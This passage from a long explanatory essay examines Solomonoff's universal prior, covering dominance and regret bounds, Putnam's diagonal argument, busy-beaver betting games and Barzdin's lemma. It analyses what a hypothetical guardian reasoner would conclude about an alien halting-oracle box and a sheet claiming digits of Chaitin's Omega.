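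Four months before the alien story, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) presented a similar construction that needs no huge numbers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a related one against computable methods of prediction in the 1960s. Hutter's construction divides the whole numbers into blocks, with 2^(n−1) numbers in block n, and picks the number in each block to which P assigns the least probability. That probability is no more than the block's average, which is at most 1/2^(n−1). The rival assigns the same number 1/(n(n+1)), and these amounts add up to 1. Block 21 contains about a million numbers, so P assigns its least likely member at most about one in a million, while the rival assigns it 1/462. In block 41, the rival's probability is more than 600 million times P's.

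If P is computable, this rival is computable too, because a program can find the smallest of finitely many probabilities. So no computable prior dominates all computable priors. Solomonoff's prior does, but it is not computable. It belongs to a wider class, the priors whose values a program can approach from below, and it dominates every prior in that class. The construction does not contradict this, because finding the least likely number in a block under Solomonoff's prior generally takes a halting oracle, so the rival falls outside the class.

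### Machines that can revise their output

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a proposal that falls between Solomonoff's prior and the set-theoretic one. The machines normally used in this theory can never change a digit once they have printed it. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber let machines edit their earlier output, as long as each digit eventually stops changing. He counted an object as describable if some finite program settles on it in this way, even if nobody can tell when a given digit has become final. Mathematicians call such objects computable in the limit.

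This is enough to produce the correct answers of the aliens' box. A program writes 0, for "never stops", next to every piece of code. It then runs all the pieces in parallel and changes a 0 to a 1 whenever one stops. Each digit changes at most once, so each eventually becomes correct, but a reader who sees a 0 never knows whether it will change. Schmidhuber imagined a universe whose apparently random events come from a list like this.

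Another example is Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a random program halts. A program can estimate Omega by running all programs in parallel, starting its estimate at zero, and adding the probability of each program when it halts. Each digit of the estimate eventually stops changing, but no computable function bounds how long that takes. An ordinary program that prints the first million binary digits of Omega must be about a million bits long, while a program that can revise its output needs only a fixed routine and the number one million.

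Schmidhuber defined an intermediate kind of machine that can revise its output only upwards, as the estimate of Omega does. It can produce both Omega and the list of halting answers. Feeding it random bits produces a prior that dominates Solomonoff's and gives some strings far more probability. The new prior is harder to approximate, because its estimates can go up or down, whereas estimates of Solomonoff's prior only rise towards the true value.

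If machines can revise their output freely, and not only upward, the resulting prior isn't even computable in the limit. Nor can any program determine, even in the limit, whether a given program's output will ever settle. Schmidhuber also showed that some strings have short descriptions on these machines but not on the upward-only kind, which makes them in a sense more random than Omega. His 2002 article, *Hierarchies of Generalized Kolmogorov Complexities and Nonenumerable Universal Measures*, repeats the result that no prior computable in the limit dominates all the others. Hutter proves this by adding a halting oracle to the argument about computable priors. That works because, as Chernov and Schmidhuber note, the functions computable in the limit are exactly those computable with a halting oracle. Schmidhuber's proposal therefore extends to the first oracle on Dai's ladder but not to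 the next.

This view is also harder to test. Schmidhuber conceded that if uncomputable patterns of this kind lay behind the noise in our universe, they might be undetectable in principle. He thought the results were mainly of philosophical interest.

### Finney's defence of zero, and what the regress proves

Finney took the regress as a reason to stay with computable possibilities. Replying in Dai's thread, he started from the idea that a halting oracle would need an actual infinity somewhere inside it. Physicists usually treat an infinity in a theory as a sign that the theory is wrong or incomplete. They hope, for example, that quantum gravity will remove the infinities that relativity predicts in black holes. Finney admitted that this attitude doesn't come from observation. Even Newton's theory of gravity, applied to point masses, allows a halting oracle on paper. He thought the disbelief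 came from convictions about mathematics, and he doubted that any finite set of observations could overturn them. Faking the box might take enormous but finite resources. Anyone who doubts that the aliens have those resources, he argued, should be infinitely more doubtful that they can manage infinities.

Finney also saw no place to stop after admitting the first oracle. He wrote that it would be absurd to accept infinities up to some arbitrary size and dismiss larger ones as mysticism. He wanted a theory of everything to be simple, distinctive and ideally unique. Solomonoff's prior already falls short of this because it depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. Finney called this a major flaw and thought oracles would make it infinitely worse. He concluded that the aliens were cheating, and that imagining they were honest was like imagining a formula that was obviously both true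 and false.

That comparison doesn't hold. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, pointed out that oracles are not obviously inconsistent, and anyone who trusts standard set theory has to accept that they are consistent. The worry about where to stop is more serious, but ordinary computation isn't as special a stopping place as Finney suggested. Very different definitions of "computable" agree with each other, but so do the definitions one level up, where machines that revise their output can compute the same things as machines with a halting oracle.

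There are also stricter limits than computability. Schmidhuber called the restriction to computable things "somewhat arbitrary", since it allows a computation to take any amount of time that some program can calculate. He preferred a "speed prior", under which all the histories that take longer than time t to compute by the fastest general method have a total probability of about 1/t. If that prior is right, even radioactive decay follows some short, fast program. Anyone who draws the line at computable possibilities therefore has to explain why they don't draw it at quickly computable ones.

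Simplicity and uniqueness are also reasonable demands on a theory of what exists, but a person choosing a prior has to allow for that theory being wrong. Finney himself wrote in the same reply that people might be wrong about anything, so an ideal reasoner should arguably be ready to change any belief that the evidence contradicts strongly enough. A reasoner who gives a possibility a prior of zero cannot change that belief, however strong the evidence.

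The regress shows that every prior someone can define leaves out, or badly underrates, something that can be described in a slightly richer language, but it doesn't show that any particular thing has to be left out of every prior. Hutter notes that any collection of priors that fits in a numbered list has a weighted sum that dominates them all. The guardian's programmers could therefore put 99.9 per cent of the weight on Solomonoff's prior and 0.1 per cent on the hypothesis that the box is a true halting oracle. Every possible string of data would keep at least 99.9 per cent of its earlier probability, and the oracle hypothesis would no longer have zero probability. They could add the next oracle too, or the whole infinite ladder, with a weight of 1/2 for the first rung, 1/4 for the second and so on. Some stronger device would still be missing, but anyone who could describe it could add it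 in the same way.

The mixture is harder to approximate than Solomonoff's prior, and each added rung makes it harder still. Its benefit is also disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, replied to Dai that Solomonoff's prior does not assume the universe is computable, and is only meant to match every computable way of predicting it.

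## The view that the universal prior is a benchmark for computable predictors

In his reply to Dai, Yudkowsky assumes that the reasoner, rather than the world, is computable. Some program could make the same predictions as a computable reasoner, even about a halting oracle, and the universal prior already includes that program. On this view, the prior is a pool of competing predictors, and a program's weight is its initial influence on the combined prediction rather than the probability that it describes reality.

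Dai accepted that a computable human couldn't beat the prior at forecasting. Someone might come to believe in uncomputable physics, but the belief wouldn't give them an advantage. Dai then disputed whether matching every computable forecaster is enough.

### The regret bound

A common way to score a forecast is its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits, and certainty in the correct outcome gives 0. Suppose a predictor gives the successive bits of a three-bit string probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Its total loss is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. The probability it gave the whole string is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16, and −log₂(1/16) is also 4. In general, a predictor's total log loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x.

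The regret of one predictor against another is its total log loss minus the other's. Suppose a mixture M includes a predictor P with weight w. M(x) is a sum of contributions, none of them negative, and P's contribution is w × P(x). So for every string x

M(x) ≥ w × P(x)

and therefore

regret of M against P = −log₂ M(x) + log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ w

This is the dominance property from the last section, expressed in terms of scores. As Sterkenburg stresses, it holds on every sequence. The proof does not depend on where x came from, so it applies to coin tosses, the weather and an oracle's answers.

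If P has a weight of 2^(−100), which is roughly what the universal prior gives a predictor with a 100-bit program, then P can never get more than 100 bits ahead of M. Over a million observations, a 100-bit lead averages 0.0001 bits per observation. But over the first hundred observations the bound guarantees very little, because P could predict perfectly while M did no better than a coin flip. The bound also limits only P's total lead, and Sterkenburg notes that M's forecasts need not converge on the correct ones even when a rival's do.

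Demski pointed out that the bound doesn't single out Solomonoff's prior. Other uncomputable priors, including one of Schmidhuber's, dominate it and so have the same guarantee. Demski later granted that no prior could strictly beat Solomonoff's once we have to approximate it with a computer. A different prior might still have other advantages, such as letting a reasoner explicitly recognise a halting oracle given good enough evidence.

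Dai also wondered about people who use uncomputable physics to think. A customer with a working box from the aliens could consult it before making a forecast. The customer and box together are not a computable predictor, so the bound does not limit how much they could outperform the prior.

### Wrong guesses and nearly right forecasts

Two weeks into the discussion, Dai described a being with a halting oracle that tries to make the universal prior's predictions fail. Two players guess the next bit in each round. One guesses the bit that is more likely under the universal prior, and the other always guesses 0. The being works out the first player's guess and makes the next bit the opposite.

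The first player is wrong every time. The second is right whenever the first guesses 1, which happens infinitely often. If the first player ever stopped guessing 1, it would see only 1s from then on, and the universal prior would soon lead it to guess 1 again. So a trivial program's lead over the universal prior in correct guesses grows without limit.

Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns log loss, not the number of wrong guesses. He expected the prior's forecasts in this game to approach 50 per cent, so that it would lose only a finite amount to a predictor that treated every bit as a coin toss.

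The regret bound shows that he was right. A fair-coin forecast loses exactly 1 bit per round. The prior never gives the actual bit more than 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit per round, but its total loss can exceed the coin's only by a fixed amount. Even if the coin forecaster had a weight of 2^(−100), that amount would be 100 bits. When the prior gives 60 per cent to the wrong bit, it has at most 40 per cent left for the right one and loses at least 1.32 bits, which is 0.32 more than the coin. With a limit of 100 bits, this can happen at most 310 times.

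The player with the universal prior still never guesses correctly, while "always guess 0" is right half the time in the long run. No computable forecaster can beat the coin on this sequence by more than a fixed amount, because it would beat the prior by at least as much. If either bit were persistently more common, a forecaster that leaned slightly towards it would beat the coin by an ever-growing amount, so half of the bits must be 0s in the long run. A forecast of 50.001 per cent is almost as good as one of 50 per cent, but anyone who has to turn it into a guess will always choose the bit it favours, and the being can exploit that.

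Dai noted that some published guarantees for the universal prior do apply to the number of errors. Those guarantees assume that a computable process generates the data, and this being isn't computable. Yudkowsky also answered that the being can do the same to any decision procedure it can simulate, so the example provides little evidence about ordinary situations. He asked whether there was a more natural case in which a computable decision-maker did decisively better than the prior.

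### Betting on busy beavers

Dai's next example uses numbers that people can name but no program can calculate in general. BB(n), the nth busy beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine that halts can take when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(n) could solve the halting problem for n-state machines on a blank tape by running each one for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt. So no program can calculate BB(n) for every n, and the numbers grow faster than any computable function.

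Suppose someone believes that the next bit will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). They can't work out either number. But BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the expected payoff exceeds 1, and they should prefer the bet to a certain payment of 1. Dai saw no reason to deny that this person has a real belief with a definite probability. Demski found it hard to see how such a belief could guide action when nobody could calculate the value of acting on it. Dai answered that a decision-maker needs to know only which option is better, and can sometimes prove that without calculating the value of either.

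Dai then designed a game that doesn't need an adversary. The bits come in runs of 1s, with a single 0 after each run. The runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. The first three are 1, 6 and 107 bits long, and the fourth is far too long to write out. In each round the player chooses one of two bets:

- A bet on 1 pays 1/2^100, whatever the bit turns out to be.
- A bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0, and nothing otherwise.

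A human who knows the rules can see that always betting on 1 is best after the first few runs. A player who has just seen a run of length BB(2^n) and bets on 0 until that bet wins will eventually collect a payoff of 1. By then, the player could have collected about BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 by betting on 1, which is vastly more.

A cleverer program might bet on 0 only occasionally. If one of its first 2^100 attempts succeeded, the program and a 100-bit number identifying that attempt would together specify the length of the new run, given the earlier ones. But for large n, that length has no description so short. If the program needs more than 2^100 attempts, it loses more on the failed bets than it wins. So in the long run no computable strategy does better than always betting on 1.

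A player who uses the universal prior bets on 0 whenever the prior gives 0 a probability above 1/2^100. This happens in rounds that are easy to describe from the runs so far, such as the one where the new run becomes exactly twice as long as the last. For large n, the 0 never arrives in such a round. Each of these bets loses 1/2^100 compared with the human's strategy, and there are more of them in every run, so the total shortfall grows without limit.

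The shortfall is a negligible share of the winnings, because easily described rounds are extremely rare in such long runs. Dai anticipated this complaint and suggested a slower sequence, in which each run's length is the smallest number that needs more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier runs. Each run is then at most 2^101 bits longer than the last, so the mistakes make up a larger share of the rounds. But this definition, much like the Berry argument, picks out exactly the lengths that are hard to predict using the prior, which makes the game less natural.

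Yudkowsky did not accept an earlier busy-beaver game as fair. One worry is that only the human is given the rules. Adding the rules to the prior's data wouldn't solve the problem, because the prior would still give some weight to programs that put the next 0 in an easily described round, and in this game a tiny weight is enough to cause a bad bet.

The game is consistent with the regret bound. If the prior gives 0 a probability of 1/2^90 and a 1 arrives, it loses only about 10^(−27) bits, even though that probability was a thousand times too high for the bet. A forecaster that avoided all such mistakes would repeatedly lose slightly less than the prior. The regret bound implies that any computable forecaster that did so would have to lose this advantage when the 0s arrived. The human strategy avoids this because it uses no computable forecast, only a proof that one bet is better than the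 other in the long run.

The bound therefore guarantees good scores but not good decisions. In both of Dai's games, a tiny forecast error determines which way the player bets, and the sequence repeatedly makes that bet wrong. Small errors in probability matter much less in many ordinary decisions, and Yudkowsky could reasonably expect the guarantee to extend to them.

Dai admitted that people would often face choices where they could prove neither option better, and would then need a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Schmidhuber had already used a similar idea of choosing by proof in his "Gödel machine", a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted machines to look for likely improvements as well as provable ones, as people do.

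### Putnam's diagonal argument

A more basic problem is that nobody can run the universal prior. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that any method of prediction as good as this has to be uncomputable. His target was Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who hoped to define precisely how strongly a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains, Putnam treated such a definition as the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He thought the machine should meet two conditions:

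1. If the data follow a computable pattern, the machine eventually predicts it.
2. The machine's forecasts are computable, since otherwise it isn't a method that anyone could follow.

No computable predictor does well on every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that calculates its forecast for the next bit, outputs a bit that the forecast gives a probability of at most 1/2, and repeats. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never does better on it than it would by assigning probability 1/2 to every bit.

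The raven-counter from the beginning, who spread probability evenly over all proportions, makes a good example. After n observations, of which k were 1s, this reasoner gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the program outputs 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2, it begins like this:

| Bits so far | Forecast for a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
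| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |

The sequence that defeats this reasoner is 010101..., the output of the two-rule Turing machine. After 1,000 digits, the reasoner has lost about 1,005 bits, while a predictor that expects alternation has lost none. Adding the alternating pattern to the reasoner's hypotheses would fix this, but the improved reasoner would have its own diagonal sequence.

Putnam thought scientists escape the argument because they don't follow a fixed formula. They use the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and if anyone proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this method's success depends on the supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing things that aren't hypotheses, so a complete supply would have to be uncomputable. A Bayesian with access to the same supply could do just as well.

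### Why a weaker standard of computability doesn't help

The universal prior M meets Putnam's first condition but fails the second. It might still count as a method in a looser sense, because a program can approximate M(x) from below. M also dominates every other prior that can be approximated this way, so if these priors were all the possible methods, M would succeed whenever any method does. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that induction might fail but argued that it would work if any method did.

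However, forecasts are ratios of two such values, and no program can approximate those ratios from below. Sterkenburg proves this with another version of Putnam's construction. If such a program existed, we could feed it longer and longer runs of 1s until its estimate of the chance of another 1 rose above 1/2. This would happen eventually because the universal prior learns to predict an endless run of 1s. Since the estimates never overshoot, the true forecast would also be above 1/2. We could then add a 0, start another run of 1s, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence on which the universal prior loses more than 1 bit at every 0, and so loses an infinite amount in total. But the regret bound limits its loss on any computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

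The forecasts are therefore only computable in the limit. If we count everything computable in the limit as a possible method, the universal prior is no longer the best. With a halting oracle, someone can run Putnam's construction on the universal prior itself, which is in effect what Dai's adversary did. The resulting sequence is computable in the limit, and a predictor that forecasts it perfectly gains at least 1 bit per round on the universal prior forever. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument works with every stronger oracle in the hierarchy, so moving up a level never produces a predictor that is both the best at its level and a member of it.

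Someone who wants to use the universal prior also has to decide when to stop approximating it and predict the next bit, even though the estimate may still change. Sterkenburg points out that if the user stops according to a computable rule, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If the user's decisions about when to stop are uncomputable, a computer cannot carry out the method.

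### Whether it can still serve as an ideal

Defenders could say that the universal prior best balances Putnam's two conditions, since it learns every computable pattern and is nearly computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally say it fails both. If we only want a predictor that learns every computable pattern, and don't mind that nobody can compute it, a mixture of all the computable priors is simpler. Its forecasts also always add up to one, while the universal prior's sometimes don't.

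Solomonoff defended the prior by arguing that it "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". No one can fully meet this standard, as with the ideals of rationality that philosophers propose, but people could approach it by running more programs for longer. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and some limit on running time, so we learn nothing about how good a predictor is by calling it an approximation. Sterkenburg also objects that users need to know which approximations are better in the short run, and they can't learn this from the ideal. This leaves only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether that advice requires all this mathematics.

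The philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior can't rely on two of their replies to critics at once, a difficulty Sterkenburg also discusses. To the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders reply that any two versions dominate each other, so their forecasts will almost certainly converge as data accumulate. Critics also complain that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth's objection is that two computable approximations may never converge.

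For example, suppose a second reasoner puts half of its prior on the alternating pattern and uses the raven-counter's method for the other half. When both see 010101 and so on, the second reasoner is almost certain of every bit after the first 20, while the raven-counter's forecasts stay close to 50 per cent for ever. Both methods are computable, so by Sterkenburg's argument each approximates the universal prior for some choice of machine.

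A defender could accept only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible, since those would converge. But Putnam's argument implies that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. So the accepted approximations would all have to rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior was meant to rule out none. The defender could instead say that the universal prior represents their actual beliefs and the approximations are only tools for calculating it. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner can hold an uncomputable prior, because whatever such a reasoner represents and acts on seems to be computable.

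Much of the benchmark idea still works on a smaller scale. Sterkenburg notes that an active branch of machine learning studies mixtures that compete with a chosen pool of "experts", without assuming anything about where the data come from. If the pool contains a million computable predictors with equal weights, the mixture's regret against the best of them is at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, on any sequence. A reasoner with enough time to run all million can calculate this mixture exactly. The mixture still predicts badly on its own diagonal sequence, but none of the million predictors can do much better than a coin there either.

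## What the universal prior predicts about the black box

In Dai's story, the guardian concludes from its prior that no halting oracle can exist and that the sample box must have been right by luck. The universal prior is a definite mathematical object, so we can work out whether it supports these conclusions. It supports the first, in a narrow sense, but not the second, because within two weeks of correct answers the prior would make luck a hopeless explanation.

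### Which event has probability zero

Suppose the box works through all programs in order of length, and someone writes down a 1 whenever it answers "stops" and a 0 whenever it answers "never stops". The universal prior gives zero probability to this endless record being correct in every place. This follows from a theorem that Karel de Leeuw, Claude Shannon and two colleagues proved in the 1950s. *Random numbers as probabilities of machine behaviour* (Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter, 2016) explains that if a machine fed with random bits has any positive chance of computing a particular function, then an ordinary program can compute it too.

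To see why, suppose the universal machine printed the correct record for one in ten of all infinite sequences of coin tosses. A theorem of Henri Lebesgue implies that, after some finite run of opening tosses, more than half of the possible continuations would lead to the correct record. A program could store that opening run, try the continuations in parallel, and print at each position the bit that more than half of them produce. This program would solve the halting problem, which Strachey's argument shows is impossible.

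Any finite part of the record still has a positive probability, because a program can list it. The possibility that the whole record is some uncomputable sequence also has a positive probability. The universal machine can imitate a program that copies its random input straight to its output, which produces a series of fair coin flips. If the instructions for this take 10 bits, the machine does it with a probability of at least 1/1,024. All the computable sequences can be put in one numbered list, because all the programs can, and fair coin flips have zero chance of producing any given sequence on the list. An endless series of flips is therefore almost certain to be uncomputable.

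The probability that the universal prior gives to the world's data being computable depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. In *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle*, Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2016) showed that for any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, some universal machine fed random bits has exactly that chance of producing an endless computable output. On one machine the chance is 1/2, and the other half covers outputs that are uncomputable or that end after finitely many bits.

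The correct record's zero probability is also less striking than it sounds, since the prior gives zero to the exact outcome of any endless series of coin tosses. But the prior includes a fair-coin hypothesis, which keeps its positive probability however the tosses land, and it includes no comparable hypothesis for the oracle.

### Why a million answers cost about twenty bits

The guardian sees only a finite record, so whether it attributes the box's correct answers to luck depends on how probable the prior makes a long run of them. Dai estimated that the guardian would assign a probability of about 2^(−S) to Looks's box, which is right about programs up to some size S. If S is the number of atoms in the universe, that probability is practically zero. But for sizes that anyone could test, it is far higher than the probability of guessing every answer correctly. There are about a million programs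 of fewer than 20 bits. By Dai's formula, a box that is right about all of them has a probability of roughly one in a million, whereas a guessing box has one chance in 2^(1,000,000) of getting them all right.

The reason is a 1968 result by the Latvian computer scientist Jānis Bārzdiņš, known in English as Barzdin's lemma. Péter Gács gives a short proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021). There are 1,048,575 strings of fewer than 20 bits, and we can treat each one as a program. Suppose someone knows only how many of these programs eventually stop. They can run all of them in parallel until that many have stopped, and any program still running then will run forever. The total is therefore enough to determine whether each of the million or so programs stops, and it fits in 20 bits because it is between 0 and 1,048,575.

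Four programs can illustrate how the method works and how it can fail. Suppose A stops after 3 steps, C stops after 50, and B and D never stop. The correct number of programs that stop is 2.

| Total supplied | What happens | Answers for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The routine doesn't wait at all | 0000, wrong about A and C |
| 1 | It waits 3 steps, until A stops | 1000, wrong about C |
| 2 | It waits 50 steps, until C stops | 1010, all correct |
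| 3 or 4 | It waits for ever | None |

A total that is slightly too low causes mistakes only about the slowest programs, but one that is too high produces no answers, which is one way a program can contribute to the prior's prediction that the data will end.

A complete program also needs the counting routine and the length of the list. If these take 200 bits and 10 bits, the whole program has 230 bits, and the universal prior gives the million correct answers a probability of at least 2^(−230). The fair coin, with its 10 bits of instructions, contributes about 2^(−1,048,585). The prior's total log loss over the record is at most 230 bits. It loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 230 times in more than a million answers.

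Luck would become the less probable explanation long before that. The counting method works for any list of programs, so the scientists can ask about whichever ones they like. After 250 questions, the total takes 8 bits to write down. With 12 bits for the length of the list and 200 for the routine, the counting program is 220 bits long, compared with 260 for the coin. That makes it about a trillion times more probable than luck. At one question an hour, the scientists reach this point on the eleventh day.

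Dai had a second argument against the guardian. Suppose the scientists have established that the box is right about programs up to some size S. However large S is, the guardian gives a probability of only 2^(−100) to the box being right about programs up to size S + 100. This is true apart from small corrections, but the extra 100 bits multiply the number of programs by about 10^30. Going from programs of under 20 bits to programs of under 120 bits adds more than 10^36 answers. If the box is right about them all, the prior loses about 100 bits in total, while a person who thought there was an even chance of this loses 1 bit. The prior and this person disagree sharply about whether the whole batch is correct, but they give nearly the same forecast for almost every answer in it.

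The guardian's confidence comes from programs that work out the answers for themselves, not from trust in the box. These programs are unimaginably slow because they have to wait for the slowest program on the list to stop. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) describes another part of Barzdin's lemma, which shows how much depends on unlimited time. A program can fill in some lists, including the halting answers, by changing 0s to 1s. For some of these lists, any description that a computer can unpack within a given computable time limit must be at least a fixed fraction of the list's length. If the guardian counted only programs that met such a limit, it would need another reason to expect correct answers.

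### A sheet of digits

Dai arrived at 2^(−S) through Chaitin's Omega, to which each program that stops contributes 2^(−length). Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. We can run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that stop until the total passes 5/8. The remaining programs can then contribute less than 1/8 in total. A 3-bit program would contribute 1/8 on its own, so any 3-bit program that is still running will never stop. In the same way, we can use the first 20 digits to determine whether any program of up to 20 bits stops.

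Twenty digits of Omega therefore contain roughly the same information as a million halting answers. Gács shows that Omega stores this information as densely as possible, so the universal prior can never outperform a fair-coin forecast of Omega's digits by more than a fixed number of bits.

In 2011 someone discussing the alien puzzle online used this to build a harder case for the guardian. Instead of a box, the aliens sell a sheet of paper listing what they say are the first thousand binary digits of Omega. People quickly verify the first few digits, and later generations verify some more. (This is possible up to a point. In 2002 Cristian Calude and two colleagues computed the first 64 digits of one version of Omega.) After 30 successful checks, most people would expect the next one to succeed too. But since Omega can't be compressed, the argument goes, the prior gives the next digit a 50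 per cent chance of being right, however many checks have succeeded.

That would be correct if the guardian had seen only the digits that people had verified, but it has also seen the sheet. It only needs to predict whether each check will agree with the sheet, not Omega itself, and "the check will match the sheet" is a very short rule.

We can compare two programs for the universal machine. The first uses a thousand coin tosses to print the sheet and then one more toss for each check. The second also uses a thousand tosses for the sheet, but for each check it copies the digit it printed earlier. The second program has longer instructions, but it saves one toss per check, so each successful check doubles its probability relative to the first. If the extra instructions give it a starting weight of one in a million, the two are level after about 20 successful checks:

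| Successful checks | Probability of the copying rule | Forecast that the next check will succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.00005% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

The full prior contains countless other programs, but they can't upset this result much. Because Omega is incompressible, the whole prior gives the sheet a probability of at most c × 2^(−1,000), where c is a constant that depends on the universal machine. The copying program alone gives the sheet followed by a thousand successful checks a probability of about 2^(−1,000) / 1,000,000. Therefore

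P(all the checks succeed, given the sheet) ≥ 1 / (1,000,000 × c)

By luck alone, the probability would be 2^(−1,000). The prior's total loss on the checks is at most about 20 bits plus a constant, similar to the regret bound Sterkenburg proves for mixtures in general.

The copying rule doesn't involve Omega, programs or halting. It would work as well for a sheet of random digits if people could check them independently. The prior can't predict what the aliens will write on the next sheet, but it can learn that what they write is reliable. Similarly, if Earth bought two boxes and asked both the same questions, the prior would soon predict the second box's answers from the first's.

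### Learning a rule that covers only some of the data

The scientists' data are messier than the sheet. They contain the text of a program, the box's answer, perhaps a later result that confirms or contradicts that answer, and then another program. The rule "the result will match the answer" predicts only the results. Everything else depends on what the scientists decide to ask, and may not follow any computable pattern.

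The regret bound doesn't guarantee that the prior will learn such a rule. We could turn the rule into a complete predictor by adding a fair-coin forecast for all the other bits, and the prior's total loss would then be at most, say, 20 bits more than this predictor's. But if the prior lost 500 fewer bits than the coin forecast on the scientists' questions, it could lose 520 more bits than the rule on the results without violating the bound.

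In 2004, Hutter posed the open problem of whether the universal prior can learn to predict the regular bits of a sequence when the other bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane solved it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). In their example, every second bit copies the arbitrary bit before it, a pattern they pointed out any child would soon learn to predict. The universal prior's forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, and whether it learns the pattern depends on how this is handled. Solomonoff rescaled, or normalised, the two forecasts so that they add up to one.

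With this correction, the prior succeeds. Suppose a program reads the data so far and either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction, and its predictions are always right. If it makes infinitely many predictions, the normalised prior's probability for the bits it predicts approaches 1, whatever the other bits are. In the proof, Lattimore and colleagues consider programs that match all the data so far but then contradict a prediction. Such a program must, in effect, specify exactly where the contradiction occurs. As the data grow, these programs lose almost all their weight relative to those that continue to match the predictions.

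Without the correction, the prior can fail even on the copying rule, but only for a specially built sequence. The procedure for building one piece of this sequence starts with an empty string and tracks estimates of the prior as they rise towards their true values. Whenever the estimate for the string followed by a particular bit passes 2^(−100), the procedure adds the opposite bit. Each addition excludes more than 2^(−100) of the weight, so the process ends after fewer than 2^100 additions. The string's two continuations then have a combined weight of at most 2^(−99). But the string has a short description, namely this procedure and the number 100, so its own weight is far larger. Nearly all of that weight must belong to programs that print the string and then nothing more.

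Lattimore and colleagues join pieces of this kind together, with ever smaller thresholds, and then write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, the uncorrected prior keeps assigning substantial probability to the data ending, so its forecasts for the copied bits don't converge to 1, though they always stay above some positive constant. A guardian in this position might give 30 per cent to a result that matches the box's answer, 0.1 per cent to one that doesn't, and the rest to the data ending. If it only has to choose between "match" and "no match", it will still rely on the box. Normalising those figures would raise the forecast for a match to 99.7 per cent.

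The theorem requires a rule to indicate when it will make no prediction, and this limits how it applies to a halting oracle. Consider a rule that runs each program and predicts "stops" if the program stops. When a program runs for ever, this rule never makes a prediction and never indicates that it won't. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their theorem fails for rules like this. It does hold when the data include only questions that the rule can eventually settle. For example, if the data alternate between programs that are certain to print something and the first bit each one prints, the normalised prior learns to predict those bits, however long the programs take.

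The 2011 theorem also doesn't say how quickly the predictor learns, and it doesn't cover rules that are only probably right, which the scientists would need if their checks were sometimes wrong. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) fills both gaps for a different version of the prior. A reflective oracle answers questions about the likely output of programs that can consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions like Strachey's by sometimes answering at random. In this setting, a hypothesis can use the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the results and copies the predictor everywhere else. The two can differ only on the results, so the predictor can't offset losses on the results with gains on the scientists' questions. Its extra loss on the results is at most the length of the rule's description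 in bits, plus a constant. This comparison doesn't work for Solomonoff's prior, because a hypothesis built from that prior's forecasts is generally outside the class of hypotheses it dominates. A reflective oracle is not computable either, although a program can approximate one in the limit.

Under the universal prior, the guardian can learn that the box's answers hold up whenever anyone checks them, so it has no reason to forbid the sale. But the prior contains no single hypothesis under which the box is right about every program. It does contain a counting program long enough to match a record of any given length, and a longer record just needs a longer program. However long the record grows, the probability that the answers will stay correct for ever remains zero. The guardian would therefore expect the next answer to be right but be certain that the box will one day make a mistake or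 fall silent. The reasoner who spread probability evenly over all proportions of black ravens was in the same position.

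## How a weak tester can check a stronger device

The guardian can learn about the box only if somebody checks its answers. People can easily check answers about programs whose behaviour they already know, but those checks provide little evidence about a device that is supposed to outdo every computer on Earth. Two days after Dai posted the alien story, Finney asked how strong the evidence for a real oracle could ever be.

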